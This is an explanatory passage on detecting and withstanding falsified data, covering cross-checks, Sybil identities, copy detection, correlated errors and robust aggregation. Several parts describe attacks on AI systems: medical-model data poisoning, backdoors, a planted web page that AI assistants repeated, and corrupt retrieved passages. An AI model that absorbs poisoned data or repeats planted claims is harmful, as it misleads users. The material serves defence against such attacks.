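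They targeted the 25 lines and transformers closest to overload after a failure elsewhere, and overloaded 8 of them, but only if a particular other component also failed. Most of these overloads were less than 10% above the limit. One of the attacks required control of the meters in almost half of the system. The false readings did mislead the grid's operators, and the grid was safe mainly because those operators had kept spare capacity. The travel-time service could take a similar precaution by not redirecting all its drivers for a half-minute difference.

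### Cases in which an outside stream exposed false records

Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and websites collect these broadcasts to show where ships are. The messages carry no proof of who sent them. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, reported in *Systematic data analysis reveals false vessel tracks* (2021) that someone had faked the positions of about 100 warships. The tracks looked realistic, so he checked them against other evidence. In September 2020, for example, the broadcasts showed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five escorts heading for the Irish Sea, but satellite images of the reported position showed only water.

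In June 2021, USNI News reported a similar case in the Black Sea. Position data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. These comparisons require very little statistical analysis, because a ship can't be in two places at once. But they require an image of the right place at the right time, and satellites pass over only periodically and clouds can block their view.

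False hospital data came to light in 2020 because a study counted more Covid-19 deaths in five Australian hospitals than the official count for the whole country. The study, published by Mehra, Desai and colleagues in *The Lancet*, linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among Covid-19 patients. The company Surgisphere supplied the data, supposedly from 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. The Guardian then pointed out that the study counted 73 deaths in the five hospitals by 21 April, when the official national count was 67.

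Sapan Desai, who ran Surgisphere and co-wrote the study, said a hospital in Asia had been assigned to Australia by mistake. That could have explained the Australian figure, so the contradiction didn't prove that the rest of the data were false. But it gave outsiders a good reason to ask for the records. Surgisphere wouldn't give the full dataset to independent reviewers, and the other three authors retracted the study in June.

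This comparison could also have missed a false figure, because a false count for a part can still be smaller than the total. If the study had reported 60 Australian deaths, the figure would have passed, even though it's implausible that five hospitals accounted for nearly all the deaths in the country. Critics made a similar argument about Africa, where the study's hospitals would have had to treat a remarkably large share of the continent's known cases.

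A defender can also compare a trained model's answers with an outside source, which helps when the training data are too large to check. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false medical claims made it more likely to give harmful answers. In one test, this was a million of 100 billion tokens, or about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have detected the attack.

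Alber and colleagues then checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Their program extracts medical claims from an answer, converts each into two concepts and the relationship between them, and flags any claim that has no match in the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. The reported F1 score, which combines this detection rate with the share of flagged passages that were harmful, was 85.7%, which implies that share was about 80%.

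The other 20% were false alarms, and that share would be higher in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. The method also treats a missing entry as a contradiction, so it may flag a true finding that is too new or too obscure to be in the graph. The graph must come from sources that the attacker can't edit, and someone has to keep it up to date.

### Where there is nothing to compare

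None of these comparisons can detect a false record when only one stream reports on the fact, because there is nothing to compare it with. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain demonstrated this in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI – and it only took 20 minutes* (2026). He published a page on his own website naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a championship he had invented. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

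The claim was silly but a good test, because nobody else had written about the subject and an assistant looking for a second source would have found none. The assistant could still have told the user that the claim came from a single page on the website of the person it praised. GDI's test of obscure pro-Kremlin claims posed the same problem on a more serious subject.

A cross-check can find that the streams agree, that they disagree, or that there is nothing to compare. A defender shouldn't treat the last result as confirmation. If a system records it as a pass, an attacker can avoid the check by choosing a subject that only one stream covers.

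Backdoors are even harder to detect, because no honest stream contains the trigger. The defender could compare the model's answers with those of a second model trained on different data, but the answers will normally differ only on inputs that contain the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

Some facts have only one possible source, so comparing streams can test only the facts around them. If a survey respondent claims to support a candidate, no other stream records what that person really thinks. The pollster can compare the poll's total with the election result, but only after the poll has had its effect. Similarly, a shop's sales records can show whether a reviewer bought a product, but not whether they liked it.

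Coverage may also be partial, and what matters then is whether the attacker knows where the gaps are. Suppose sensors cover a fifth of the roads in a city, and the attacker targets ten roads without knowing which have sensors. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 89%

An attacker who can see the sensors will choose ten roads without them, and the chance of detection falls to zero. The service could restore the 89% chance by sending test cars to a fifth of the roads each day, chosen at random and kept secret, but this would be expensive in a large city. A cheaper plan would concentrate the test cars on roads where a few false reports could divert a lot of traffic, though the choice among those roads would still have to be unpredictable.

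## Checking that the streams are independent

Cross-checking can fail if the same attacker can write to both streams, or if one stream's figures come from the other. The defender therefore has to check whether two streams that agree are independent.

The three parts of independence are separate control of the streams, no copying (whether from each other or from a shared third source) and separate honest errors. Two streams can meet one of these conditions and fail another:

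| Example | What fails | Effect on ordinary accuracy | Effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two makes of roadside sensor, with one maintenance password for both | Separate control | None | One stolen password falsifies both |
| A travel website that republishes another company's times | No copying | The second stream adds nothing | Falsifying the original falsifies the copy |
| Two companies' sensors that both misread traffic in heavy rain | Separate errors | Both are wrong together when it rains | The attacker still has to break into both |

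Shared control of the streams matters most in an attack, while shared errors matter most for ordinary accuracy. A shared password is easy to overlook because it does no harm in normal operation, and the readings don't reveal that one person could falsify them all. Copying data from one stream to another reduces accuracy and also helps an attacker. In Wang and colleagues' tests, false accident reports on Waze also appeared on Google Maps, so anyone who used one map to confirm the other would have counted the same false report twice.

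### One actor posing as many

Who controls the sources also matters within a single stream. An average of 1,000 phone reports is hard to shift when each phone has a different owner, but someone who runs most of the phones can shift it easily.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed how hard it is to tell these cases apart. He considered a network of computers that know one another only through messages. Suppose one of them hears from two apparent senders and no trusted authority vouches for either. The only direct way for the senders to prove that they are separate is to do something that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time or storing two large files. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

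- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. A service that wants to admit cheap phones needs a test that a cheap phone can pass, and a server a thousand times as powerful can pass it a thousand times.
- If the service doesn't test everyone at once, the attacker can pass one test, free the resources and pass the next, without limit.
- If newcomers can join when q existing members vouch for them, q dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like.
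- If the honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even a weak attacker can satisfy one group of q members after another, under a different name each time. With 1,000 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, that allows 200 identities.

A system can withstand fewer dishonest people when each of them can present many identities. If it works with up to 20% false identities, and each attacker can present 200, it can fail once 0.1% of its participants are dishonest.

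Douceur concluded that only a trusted authority can rule out this attack under realistic conditions. He also warned that some systems rely implicitly on an authority. A system that identifies computers by their internet addresses, for example, relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and an unrelated change in the allocation rules can undermine it. Waze's text-message codes also relied on phone companies, and people got around the codes with disposable numbers. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers on the subject either proposed certification by an authority or offered no solution. It adds that Douceur gave no method for the authority to ensure that each person gets only one certificate.

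In practice, a defender usually tries to make false identities expensive, and has four main ways to do so.

The first is proof of identity, such as a passport or a bank account. This is probably the strongest, because another institution has already checked the person. But attackers can buy or steal verified accounts, and some honest contributors will leave rather than give up their anonymity.

Charging for registration is simpler, but it can cost honest drivers more in total than it costs the attacker. On the main road, 53 false reports of 20 minutes are enough to divert traffic. If each phone can report once a day and costs $5 to register, the attacker pays $265 for 53 phones, while the 1,000 honest drivers pay $5,000. A refundable deposit would be fairer, but the service could keep the attacker's deposits only if it could tell which reports were false.

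Physical presence is harder to fake from a distance. The service could post a code to a street address, or accept reports only from phones that pass a roadside beacon. These checks would stop a server that runs virtual cars, but they wouldn't have stopped Simon Weckert, whose 99 phones really were on the street.

The last defence is to check the links between contributors. Wang and colleagues proposed that phones record when they come close to one another. An attacker can invent any number of meetings between virtual cars, but can't fake one with a real driver without a device on the road, so the virtual cars form a cluster with few links to anyone else. Counting these links is safer than asking members to vouch for newcomers, because the attacker's accounts can't supply links to honest drivers.

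AI agents have mainly made it easier to behave like many separate people, as Westwood's survey agent (2025) and Nguyen and colleagues' coordinated fake shoppers (2026) showed. It is unclear whether the identities themselves have become cheaper, because neither study measured the cost of obtaining accounts, and neither did Zhang and colleagues' tests of survey agents (2026).

AI agents probably change little for the travel-time service, since a short script could already imitate a car in 2015. They matter more for surveys and reviews, where defenders have relied on the work it takes to write convincingly as many different people. They may also weaken defences based on links, if those are online friendships that an agent can form by chatting. They don't help an attacker get a phone past a roadside beacon.

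### Why shared mistakes reveal copying

Two accurate streams agree most of the time, so agreement alone is weak evidence that one copies the other. Agreement on a mistake is much stronger evidence, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, and two streams whose errors are independent will seldom contain the same wrong one.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), turned this idea into a calculation. Suppose each source errs on 10% of items and is equally likely to give any of ten wrong values. A copier copies 80% of its items and fills in the rest itself. For a single item, the probabilities are:

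| What the two sources do | If they are independent | If one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the right value | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882 | × 1.09 |
| Give the same wrong value | 10 × 0.01² = 0.001 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0802 | × 80.2 |
| Give different values | 0.189 | 0.2 × 0.189 = 0.0378 | × 0.2 |

The last column is the third divided by the second. By Bayes' rule, the defender starts with the odds that one source copies the other and multiplies them by the relevant factor for each item. One shared error raises the odds more than 50 shared truths do together.

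Suppose two sources agree on 17 of 20 items, and the defender initially estimates a 20% chance that one copies the other. If all 17 shared values are right, that estimate falls to about 0.8%. If two of the 17 are wrong, it rises to about 98%, even though the overall rate of agreement is the same.

The factor of 80 applies only when there are many equally likely mistakes. If every source that errs gives the same wrong value, such as last year's travel time, a shared error multiplies the odds by only about 8. A defender should therefore give more weight to unusual shared mistakes than to common ones. Complete agreement over a long list is also suspicious, even when every value is right, because independent sources with these error rates would disagree on about 19% of items.

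This calculation requires the defender to know which values are wrong, but the defender may be comparing sources to find that out. Dong and colleagues solved this with a program that first estimates which sources copy from which, then discounts the copied values in a vote on which values are correct. It uses the winning values to estimate the copying again, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

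In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five, the second agrees with it on three, and the fourth and fifth copy the third, with a few changes. A simple vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. On its first pass, the program can't distinguish true values from errors, so it puts the chance of copying between the first two sources at 87%. Once it has provisional answers, it finds that those two share only true values and lowers the chance to 18%, but it still rates copying among the other three as likely. It then gets four employers right, and all five when it also gives more weight to accurate sources.

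Dong and colleagues also tried the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, covering 1,263 books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the names on the covers. The most common list was right for 71 books. Discounting copied lists raised this to 83, and weighting the shops by their estimated accuracy as well raised it to 87.

### Copying among real websites

Copying can spread a false story far beyond its origin. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. Copying also affects routine data that people have little reason to doubt.

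Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared what websites published about 1,000 stocks in July 2011 and 1,200 flights in December 2011. They looked for groups of sites that shared their data, and tested how often the most common value was right. They then kept one site from each group and tested again.

| | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 55 | 38 |
| Websites in copying groups | 13 | 16 |
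| Average accuracy within each group | 75% to 92% | 53% to 93% |
| Most common value correct, all websites | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Most common value correct, one website per group | 92.3% | 92.7% |

For flights, removing 11 duplicate sites cut the share of wrong answers from 13.6% to 7.3%. The two largest groups of flight sites were only 71% and 53% accurate, so their repeated errors often won the vote. When 50% to 60% of the sites gave the most common value, it was right only half the time. The largest group of stock sites, 11 sites that all took their data from the company Financial Content, was 92% accurate, so counting it 11 times did less damage.

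The stock figures are less certain than the flight figures because Li and colleagues took the airlines' own websites as correct for flights, but had to rely on a vote among five well-known financial sites for stocks. They found the copying partly through visible signs, such as identical page layouts, partners' logos and search boxes borrowed from another site. If other sites copied without leaving such signs, copying was more common than reported. Li and colleagues also warn that wrong information about copying can make the combined answers less accurate, so a defender shouldn't discount a stream on a weak suspicion.

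An attacker has a reason to avoid copy detection, while none of these websites had an obvious one. Dong and colleagues simulated a group of falsifiers facing 25 other sources, only five of which were independent. When each falsifier copied all its values from a leader, even 1,000 of them couldn't change one true value. When the leader gave true values for everything else, and the others copied 80% of their values and picked the rest at random, four falsifiers were enough to change it.

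Random values help the attacker because each disagreement on an item multiplies the odds of copying by 0.2. One shared error multiplies the odds by 80, so three disagreements more than cancel it. The program also gave the leader's false value more weight because of the leader's accuracy.

The method did better against an attacker with more values to change, but not always. Falsifying five values took more than 700 of these careful falsifiers, but a less accurate group, whose members copied only half of their values, needed at most 100 members to falsify 50 values. Copy detection is therefore good at removing careless duplicates, but a clean result doesn't prove that nobody has coordinated the sources.

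### Mistakes that nobody copied

Streams can also share errors when nobody copies anything. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Like cross-checking, this method relies on separate sources making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases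 and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the rest succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates implied about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer also forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders, and checked for only one. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the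 specification for these faults. A common background doesn't seem to explain them either, since the common faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

Voting would still have reduced failures. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average. The counts imply that at least two of three programs picked at random from the 27 would fail on about 37 in a million. If failures had been independent, that figure would have been about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

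The experiment used short programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications, and said it didn't make the method useless.

More testing can't always settle whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. Joint failures at that level would be too rare for testing to measure their rate.

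The question has become more practical because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting again with writing many versions of a program from one specification. If one model writes every version, they may all contain the same mistakes. A defender's streams could also share mistakes if one AI model extracts the facts from all of them, or if they all contain text that one model wrote.

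### The effective number of streams

If the errors of n streams are correlated, averaging them removes less error than n independent streams would. Suppose each stream's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With m independent streams, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of streams:

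m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

*The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method* (Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2009) uses this formula for repeated measurements on the same patient or within the same medical trial.

| Streams | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

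The effective number of streams never exceeds 1/r, however many there are. Ten streams with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent streams, and another 90 of the same kind would add less than 0.2. One new stream with unrelated errors would raise the effective number by 1, if the service gave it enough weight.

The formula also applies to the records within a stream. Suppose a positioning fault in a popular phone gives the 1,000 honest reports on the main road a correlation of only 0.01. They then carry only as much information as about 91 independent reports, and the standard error of their average rises from 0.063 to 0.21 minutes. If the service still raised an alarm whenever phones and sensors differed by 0.35 minutes, it would have a false alarm about one day in eight instead of the expected one in 370.

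Correlation between readings reduces the amount of evidence less if it weakens as the readings get further apart in time. Faes and colleagues consider a series in which each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on. They calculate that 100 such readings are worth 34 independent ones. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the 100 readings would be worth only 2.

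The effective number describes how well an average works, but it can be badly misleading about rare failures. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the correlation between two programs' failures was only about 0.02 on average, so by the formula three programs were equivalent to 2.9 independent ones. Yet two programs failed together about 36 times as often as they would have if independent.

The defender also can't work out r from the gap between two streams. The variance of the gap is 2σ²(1 − r), so two accurate streams with separate errors can produce the same gaps as two inaccurate streams with shared errors. To tell these cases apart, the defender needs a trusted reference, such as travel times from its own test cars on the same road. It could subtract those times from both streams and check whether the remaining errors rise and fall together.

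Even a careful estimate of r from quiet times doesn't show what one attacker could do. Phone and sensor errors might be uncorrelated for a year, and someone with a password to both databases could still change both the next day. High correlation also doesn't prove that one party controls the streams. When the weather turns warm in winter, most households turn down their heating, so their electricity readings fall together without any tampering.

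An attacker can also falsify electricity meter readings without producing an obvious correlation. Bhattacharjee, Thakur and Das, in *Towards Fast and Semi-supervised Identification of Smart Meters Launching Data Falsification Attacks* (2018), note that most earlier defences assumed a few customers were each stealing electricity separately. They considered an organised attacker who controls between 1% and 90% of the meters. In one of their attacks, the attacker raises half of the false readings and lowers the other half.

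### A checklist for common control

Since the data can't show who is able to write to a stream, the defender has to look it up. For each stream, the defender should list:

| What to list | Question to ask | Example of a hidden link |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who owns or runs the stream? | Many news websites with one operator |
| Suppliers | Who makes, installs and maintains the equipment? | One contractor who services two makes of sensor |
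| Software | What programs collect, convert or interpret the records? | One AI model that reads every document |
| Upstream data | Where do the records come from before they reach the stream? | The data company behind 11 stock websites |
| Write credentials | Which passwords, keys and network connections would let someone change the records? | One cloud account that stores both phone and sensor data |

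Network connections belong on the list too. MITRE gives the example of a server that checks whether a person controls a website by requesting a particular file from it. An attacker who intercepts the request can send back any answer. Sending the request from several places by different routes might help, but repeating it over the same connection wouldn't.

Anything listed under more than one stream links those streams. The defender can then assume an attacker controls each listed item in turn, and count how many streams remain uncompromised. Suppose the travel-time service collects data from phones, roadside sensors, buses, its own test cars and the city's traffic department. If one cloud account stores the phone, bus and test-car data, an attacker who steals a single password controls three of the five streams and can outvote the other two. Giving each of those three streams its own account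 and administrator would protect the service better than adding a sixth stream to the shared account.

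## Deciding what to believe when streams disagree

If the phones report 15 minutes for a road and the roadside sensors report 10, the disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not which stream to believe. A third stream can settle the question. Suppose buses also report 10 minutes. If an attacker controls at most one of the three streams, then at least one of the two streams reporting 10 has not been tampered with, so 10 is right. If the attacker controls two streams and makes them report the same false time, following the majority gives the wrong answer.

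A vote generally works as long as attackers control fewer than half of the streams, so five streams can tolerate two false ones and seven can tolerate three. The streams have to be independent, because if ten streams share one password, an attacker who steals it can falsify all ten. A service with only two streams needs a trusted reference, such as its own test car, to break the tie.

### Averages, trimmed averages and medians

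The limit of one half also applies to the records within a stream. The service can combine a day's phone reports in several ways. The ordinary average uses every report. A trimmed average first discards a fixed share at each end, such as the lowest and highest 10%. The median is the middle report. The table shows how each method responds when an attacker adds false reports to the 1,000 honest ones, assuming those follow a normal curve.

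| False reports | Average (minutes) | 10% trimmed average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 100 of 20 minutes | 10.91 | 10.37 | 10.25 |
| 100 of 500 minutes | 54.5 | 10.37 | 10.25 |
| 300 of 500 minutes | 123.1 | 90.5 | 10.77 |
| 1,001 of 500 minutes | 255.1 | 255.5 | 500.0 |

The trimmed average withstands 100 false reports, whatever their values, because trimming removes them all. If 300 reports are false, 170 of them remain after trimming and ruin the result. This trimmed average withstands at most 111 false reports, so its breakdown point is about 10%, compared with practically zero for the ordinary average and about one half for the median.

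Without outside information, no method can reliably tell which records are honest once half or more are false. The attacker can give the false records the same spread as the honest ones but a different centre (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016, *Learning from Untrusted Data*). If 1,000 reports cluster around 10 minutes and another 1,000 around 20, nothing in the data shows which group is honest.

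A high breakdown point doesn't always make an estimate harder to shift by a small amount. The median depends on how many reports lie above it, not on how far above. An attacker needs 198 false reports to raise it by half a minute, enough to divert traffic to the side street, whether those reports give 12 minutes or 500. Raising the ordinary average that far takes 53 false reports of 20 minutes, but 334 of 12 minutes. So if a screen already blocks extreme reports, switching from the average to the median could make the attack easier. The median also has a larger random error on genuine data, about 0.079 minutes compared with 0.063 for the average and 0.065 for the trimmed average.

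### Why it helps to keep streams separate

A robust estimate limits the harm from false records but doesn't remove it. As with an ordinary average, the bias depends on the attacker's share of the data, not on how much data there is. More data can remove the error only if the service keeps its streams separate.

Suppose an attacker controls one of three streams with equal numbers of reports and fills it with very high values. If the service pools all the reports, a third of them are false and the median is about 1.35 minutes too high. The service could instead average each stream separately and take the median of the three averages. The false average is then the highest, so the median is the higher of the other two, which is wrong only by random error.

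| Reports in each stream | Error of the pooled median (minutes) | Mean error of the median of three averages (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.35 | 0.06 |
| 40,000 | 1.35 | 0.006 |

### The multi-stream theorem

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that this advantage extends from averages to a wide range of learned models. They consider N streams with m records each, where m counts all the records in a stream, not just the false ones. The attacker knows all the honest records and the learning method, controls a fraction α of the streams, and can replace the records in those streams with anything. They ask whether a learner with enough data can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error, which is the error of the best model of the kind it is fitting.

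Konstantinov and colleagues recount a 1993 result by Kearns and Li for learners that draw on a single pool of records. If an attacker corrupts each record with probability ε, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε / (1 − ε), however much data it has. If ε is 9.1%, that limit is 10%.

An attacker who supplies a small share of the records can still keep a model from learning what happens in a rare case by concentrating false records on it. Suppose a model predicts whether a road is open, and 100 of its 1,000 honest records come from snowy days and say the road was open. The attacker adds 100 records that say the road was closed on snowy days. The snowy-day records are now evenly split, so the model can only guess whether the road is open in snow. The split stays even if the service collects a thousand times as much data and the attacker supplies the same share of it.

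If the records arrive in separate streams and the attacker controls fewer than half of them, a suitable learner can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error as the number of records in each stream grows. In the snowy road example, most streams would still show the road as open. The theorem requires that the honest streams all draw their records from the same distribution. It also requires that, with enough honest data, every model under consideration performs about as well on the sample as it would in general. For models that choose between two labels, this second requirement holds whenever learning from honest data is possible.

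The algorithm has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between every two streams. If R<sub>i</sub>(h) is the average error of model h on stream i, the distance between streams i and j is the largest value of |R<sub>i</sub>(h) − R<sub>j</sub>(h)| for any model h.
2. Keep a stream if it lies within a threshold distance of at least half of the other streams.
3. Train a model in the ordinary way on all the streams that remain.

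The threshold is the distance that random error could plausibly put between two honest streams, so it shrinks as m grows. Every honest stream passes, because the honest streams are a majority and lie close to one another. There are too few false streams for one to pass by lying close only to others, so any false stream that passes must lie close to at least one honest stream, and training on it does little harm.

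The travel-time model has only one parameter, so the distance between two streams can simply be the gap between their averages. Suppose phones, roadside sensors, buses, taxis and delivery vans each supply 400 reports, and the threshold is three standard errors, or 0.42 minutes. The sensors average 10.0 minutes, the buses 10.1 and the vans 9.9. The attacker controls the phones and the taxis. If both report 13 minutes, the service rejects them because each is close only to the other, and a stream must be close to two others to pass. If both report 10.4, they pass because they are close to the sensors and the buses, but they raise the overall average only to 10.16. With 40,000 reports in each stream, the threshold would be 0.042 minutes and the attacker could do about a tenth as much harm.

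The learner doesn't need to know α, as long as it is below one half. But Konstantinov and colleagues did not consider how much computation this takes, and with complicated models it may be impractical to search for the one on which two streams differ most.

### How fast the error shrinks

With k honest streams, the learned model's error typically exceeds the best possible error by an amount of order

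1/√(km) + α/√m

if the attacker controls the same streams throughout. This leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. The term 1/√(km) is the error the learner would have if it trained on all the honest records and nothing else. The term α/√m is the additional error that the attack can cause. The table compares the two when a fifth of the streams are false. Its values are useful only for comparison with one another.

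| Streams | Records in each | 1/√(km) | α/√m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| 500 | 400 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.0035 |

A learner with a single honest stream of 400 records would have a value of 0.05. Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that honest organisations can gain by sharing data even if some others are malicious.

The last two rows of the table have the same total number of records, but the error is lower with a few long streams than with many short ones. Adding streams doesn't reduce α/√m if the attacker controls the same share of the new ones. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that, for any learning algorithm, there are cases in which an attacker has more than a 5% chance of causing an error above α/(8m), however many streams there are. A service therefore can't benefit from the theorem by treating each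 of 1,000 phones as a stream with one record. Adding streams does help if the attacker can't control them. If one of five streams is false and the service adds 95 genuine ones, α falls from 20% to 1%.

Pooling the streams before training destroys the guarantee. For any learner that does this, there are cases in which the attacker has more than a 5% chance of causing an error above

α / [8(1 − α)]

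With a fifth of the streams false, that is about 3%, and no amount of data reduces it. The learner has discarded the information about which records came from the same stream, though the attacker is no stronger than before. A developer who merges datasets should therefore keep each record labeled with its stream and compare the streams before training on them together.

### When honest streams differ

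Real streams seldom share one distribution. Buses stop for passengers, and delivery vans may use the road at busier times than other vehicles. The threshold shrinks as data accumulate but these differences don't, so more data can make the algorithm reject more honest streams. For example, if the vans' true average is half a minute above the sensors', the service will usually treat the two as close enough with 100 reports each, when the threshold is 0.85 minutes. With 400 reports each, the threshold is 0.42 minutes, and the service will usually treat them as too far apart.

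The rejected stream may be the most useful one. Suppose a lorry breaks down near a warehouse entrance that only the delivery vans use, and their average rises to 25 minutes. The other four streams still report 10, so the service discards the only stream that recorded the delay. The numbers alone can't distinguish this from an attack on the vans' data. The service should hold a rejected stream for review and, if the matter is urgent, send a test car.

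An attacker can also exploit an honest stream that differs from the rest. Suppose the sensors average 10.0 minutes, the vans 10.5 and the buses 11.5, and the threshold is 0.42. The attacker makes the phones and taxis report 11.9. Phones, taxis and buses are then within the threshold of one another, so each has the two neighbours it needs. The sensors and vans have none, so the service rejects both. It averages the other three streams to get 11.77 minutes, even though three of the five streams were honest.

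The service can reduce this problem by comparing the streams under the same conditions, or by subtracting differences it measured before any attack. It can also widen the threshold to allow for the remaining differences, but the attacker can use that allowance too, so the error no longer shrinks to zero. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao on streams that cover different kinds of cases but agree on the right answer for each. In that setting, a learner can still find a good model for each stream, but it can't reliably find one that is good for all of them.

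### Finding the smallest set of false sensors

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) studies a similar problem for systems such as power grids and water networks. The defender has p sensors and knows the rule for how the system's state changes over time. The attacker can make some of the sensors report anything, but controls the same ones throughout.

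They proved that the defender can recover the true state despite q false sensors if any two different states would give different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation. If two states differed on only 2q sensors, the attacker could falsify half of these, and the readings would fit either state equally well, with q false sensors in each case. So q must be less than half the total number of sensors. For almost all systems, the defender can handle any number of false sensors below this limit.

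In the earlier example with two power lines and three meters, a change on one line affects only two meters, so a single set of readings can't identify even one false meter. But if each flow depends in a known way on both flows a moment earlier, two successive sets of readings will usually identify it.

Fawzi and colleagues look for the state that explains all the readings with the fewest false sensors. This search quickly becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows, so they also propose a faster version that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of false sensors. The faster version may tolerate fewer false sensors. When every sensor measures the same fixed quantity once, it gives the median of the readings. The basic model ignores ordinary measurement noise, so a real system would also need to allow for it.

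### Voting among separately trained models

A developer with only one dataset can still use voting by splitting the data into parts, training a separate classifier on each, and taking the most common answer, as Levine and Feizi (2020) do in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part based on its own content, so adding one false record changes only one part and at most one vote.

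This makes it possible to calculate a guarantee for each answer. Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a traffic sign, with 35 votes for "stop" and 15 for "give way". Each false record can switch one vote from "stop" to "give way". Nine false records would leave a majority of 26 to 24, so the attacker needs at least ten to change the answer.

Levine and Feizi measured how many added or deleted records the classifiers could withstand while still guaranteeing the right answer for half of the test images:

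| Training data | Classifiers | Records withstood | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

More classifiers make a larger majority possible, but each one trains on less data and makes more mistakes. On the photographs, the mistakes outweighed the benefit. If the attacker can change only the labels, the classifiers can all learn from the same unlabelled images, and the results are much better. With 1,000 classifiers, the predictions for half of the photographs withstood 392 false labels, and accuracy without an attack was 89.0%.

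These guarantees don't contradict the impossibility result for a single pool, because they cover a fixed number of false records rather than a fixed share. Nine records are 0.018% of the photographs. Even so, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting as in *Deep Partition Aggregation* is optimal up to a constant factor, if its conjecture is true and each classifier learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

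The method would be very expensive for large language models. Since each false record can change one model's vote, the method can withstand at most half as many false records as there are models. To guarantee an answer against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, a developer would have to train at least 500 models, each on about 0.2% of the data.

### Answering from each document separately

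Voting takes less computation for a system that looks up documents to answer a question, because it needs only one model. Such systems usually give the model all the retrieved passages together, so one false passage can influence how the model reads the rest. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested this with a small language model. The model adopted a false answer 35.7%, 54.0% and 72.0% of the time when given one, two and three corrupt passages, and never did so in a control test with none.

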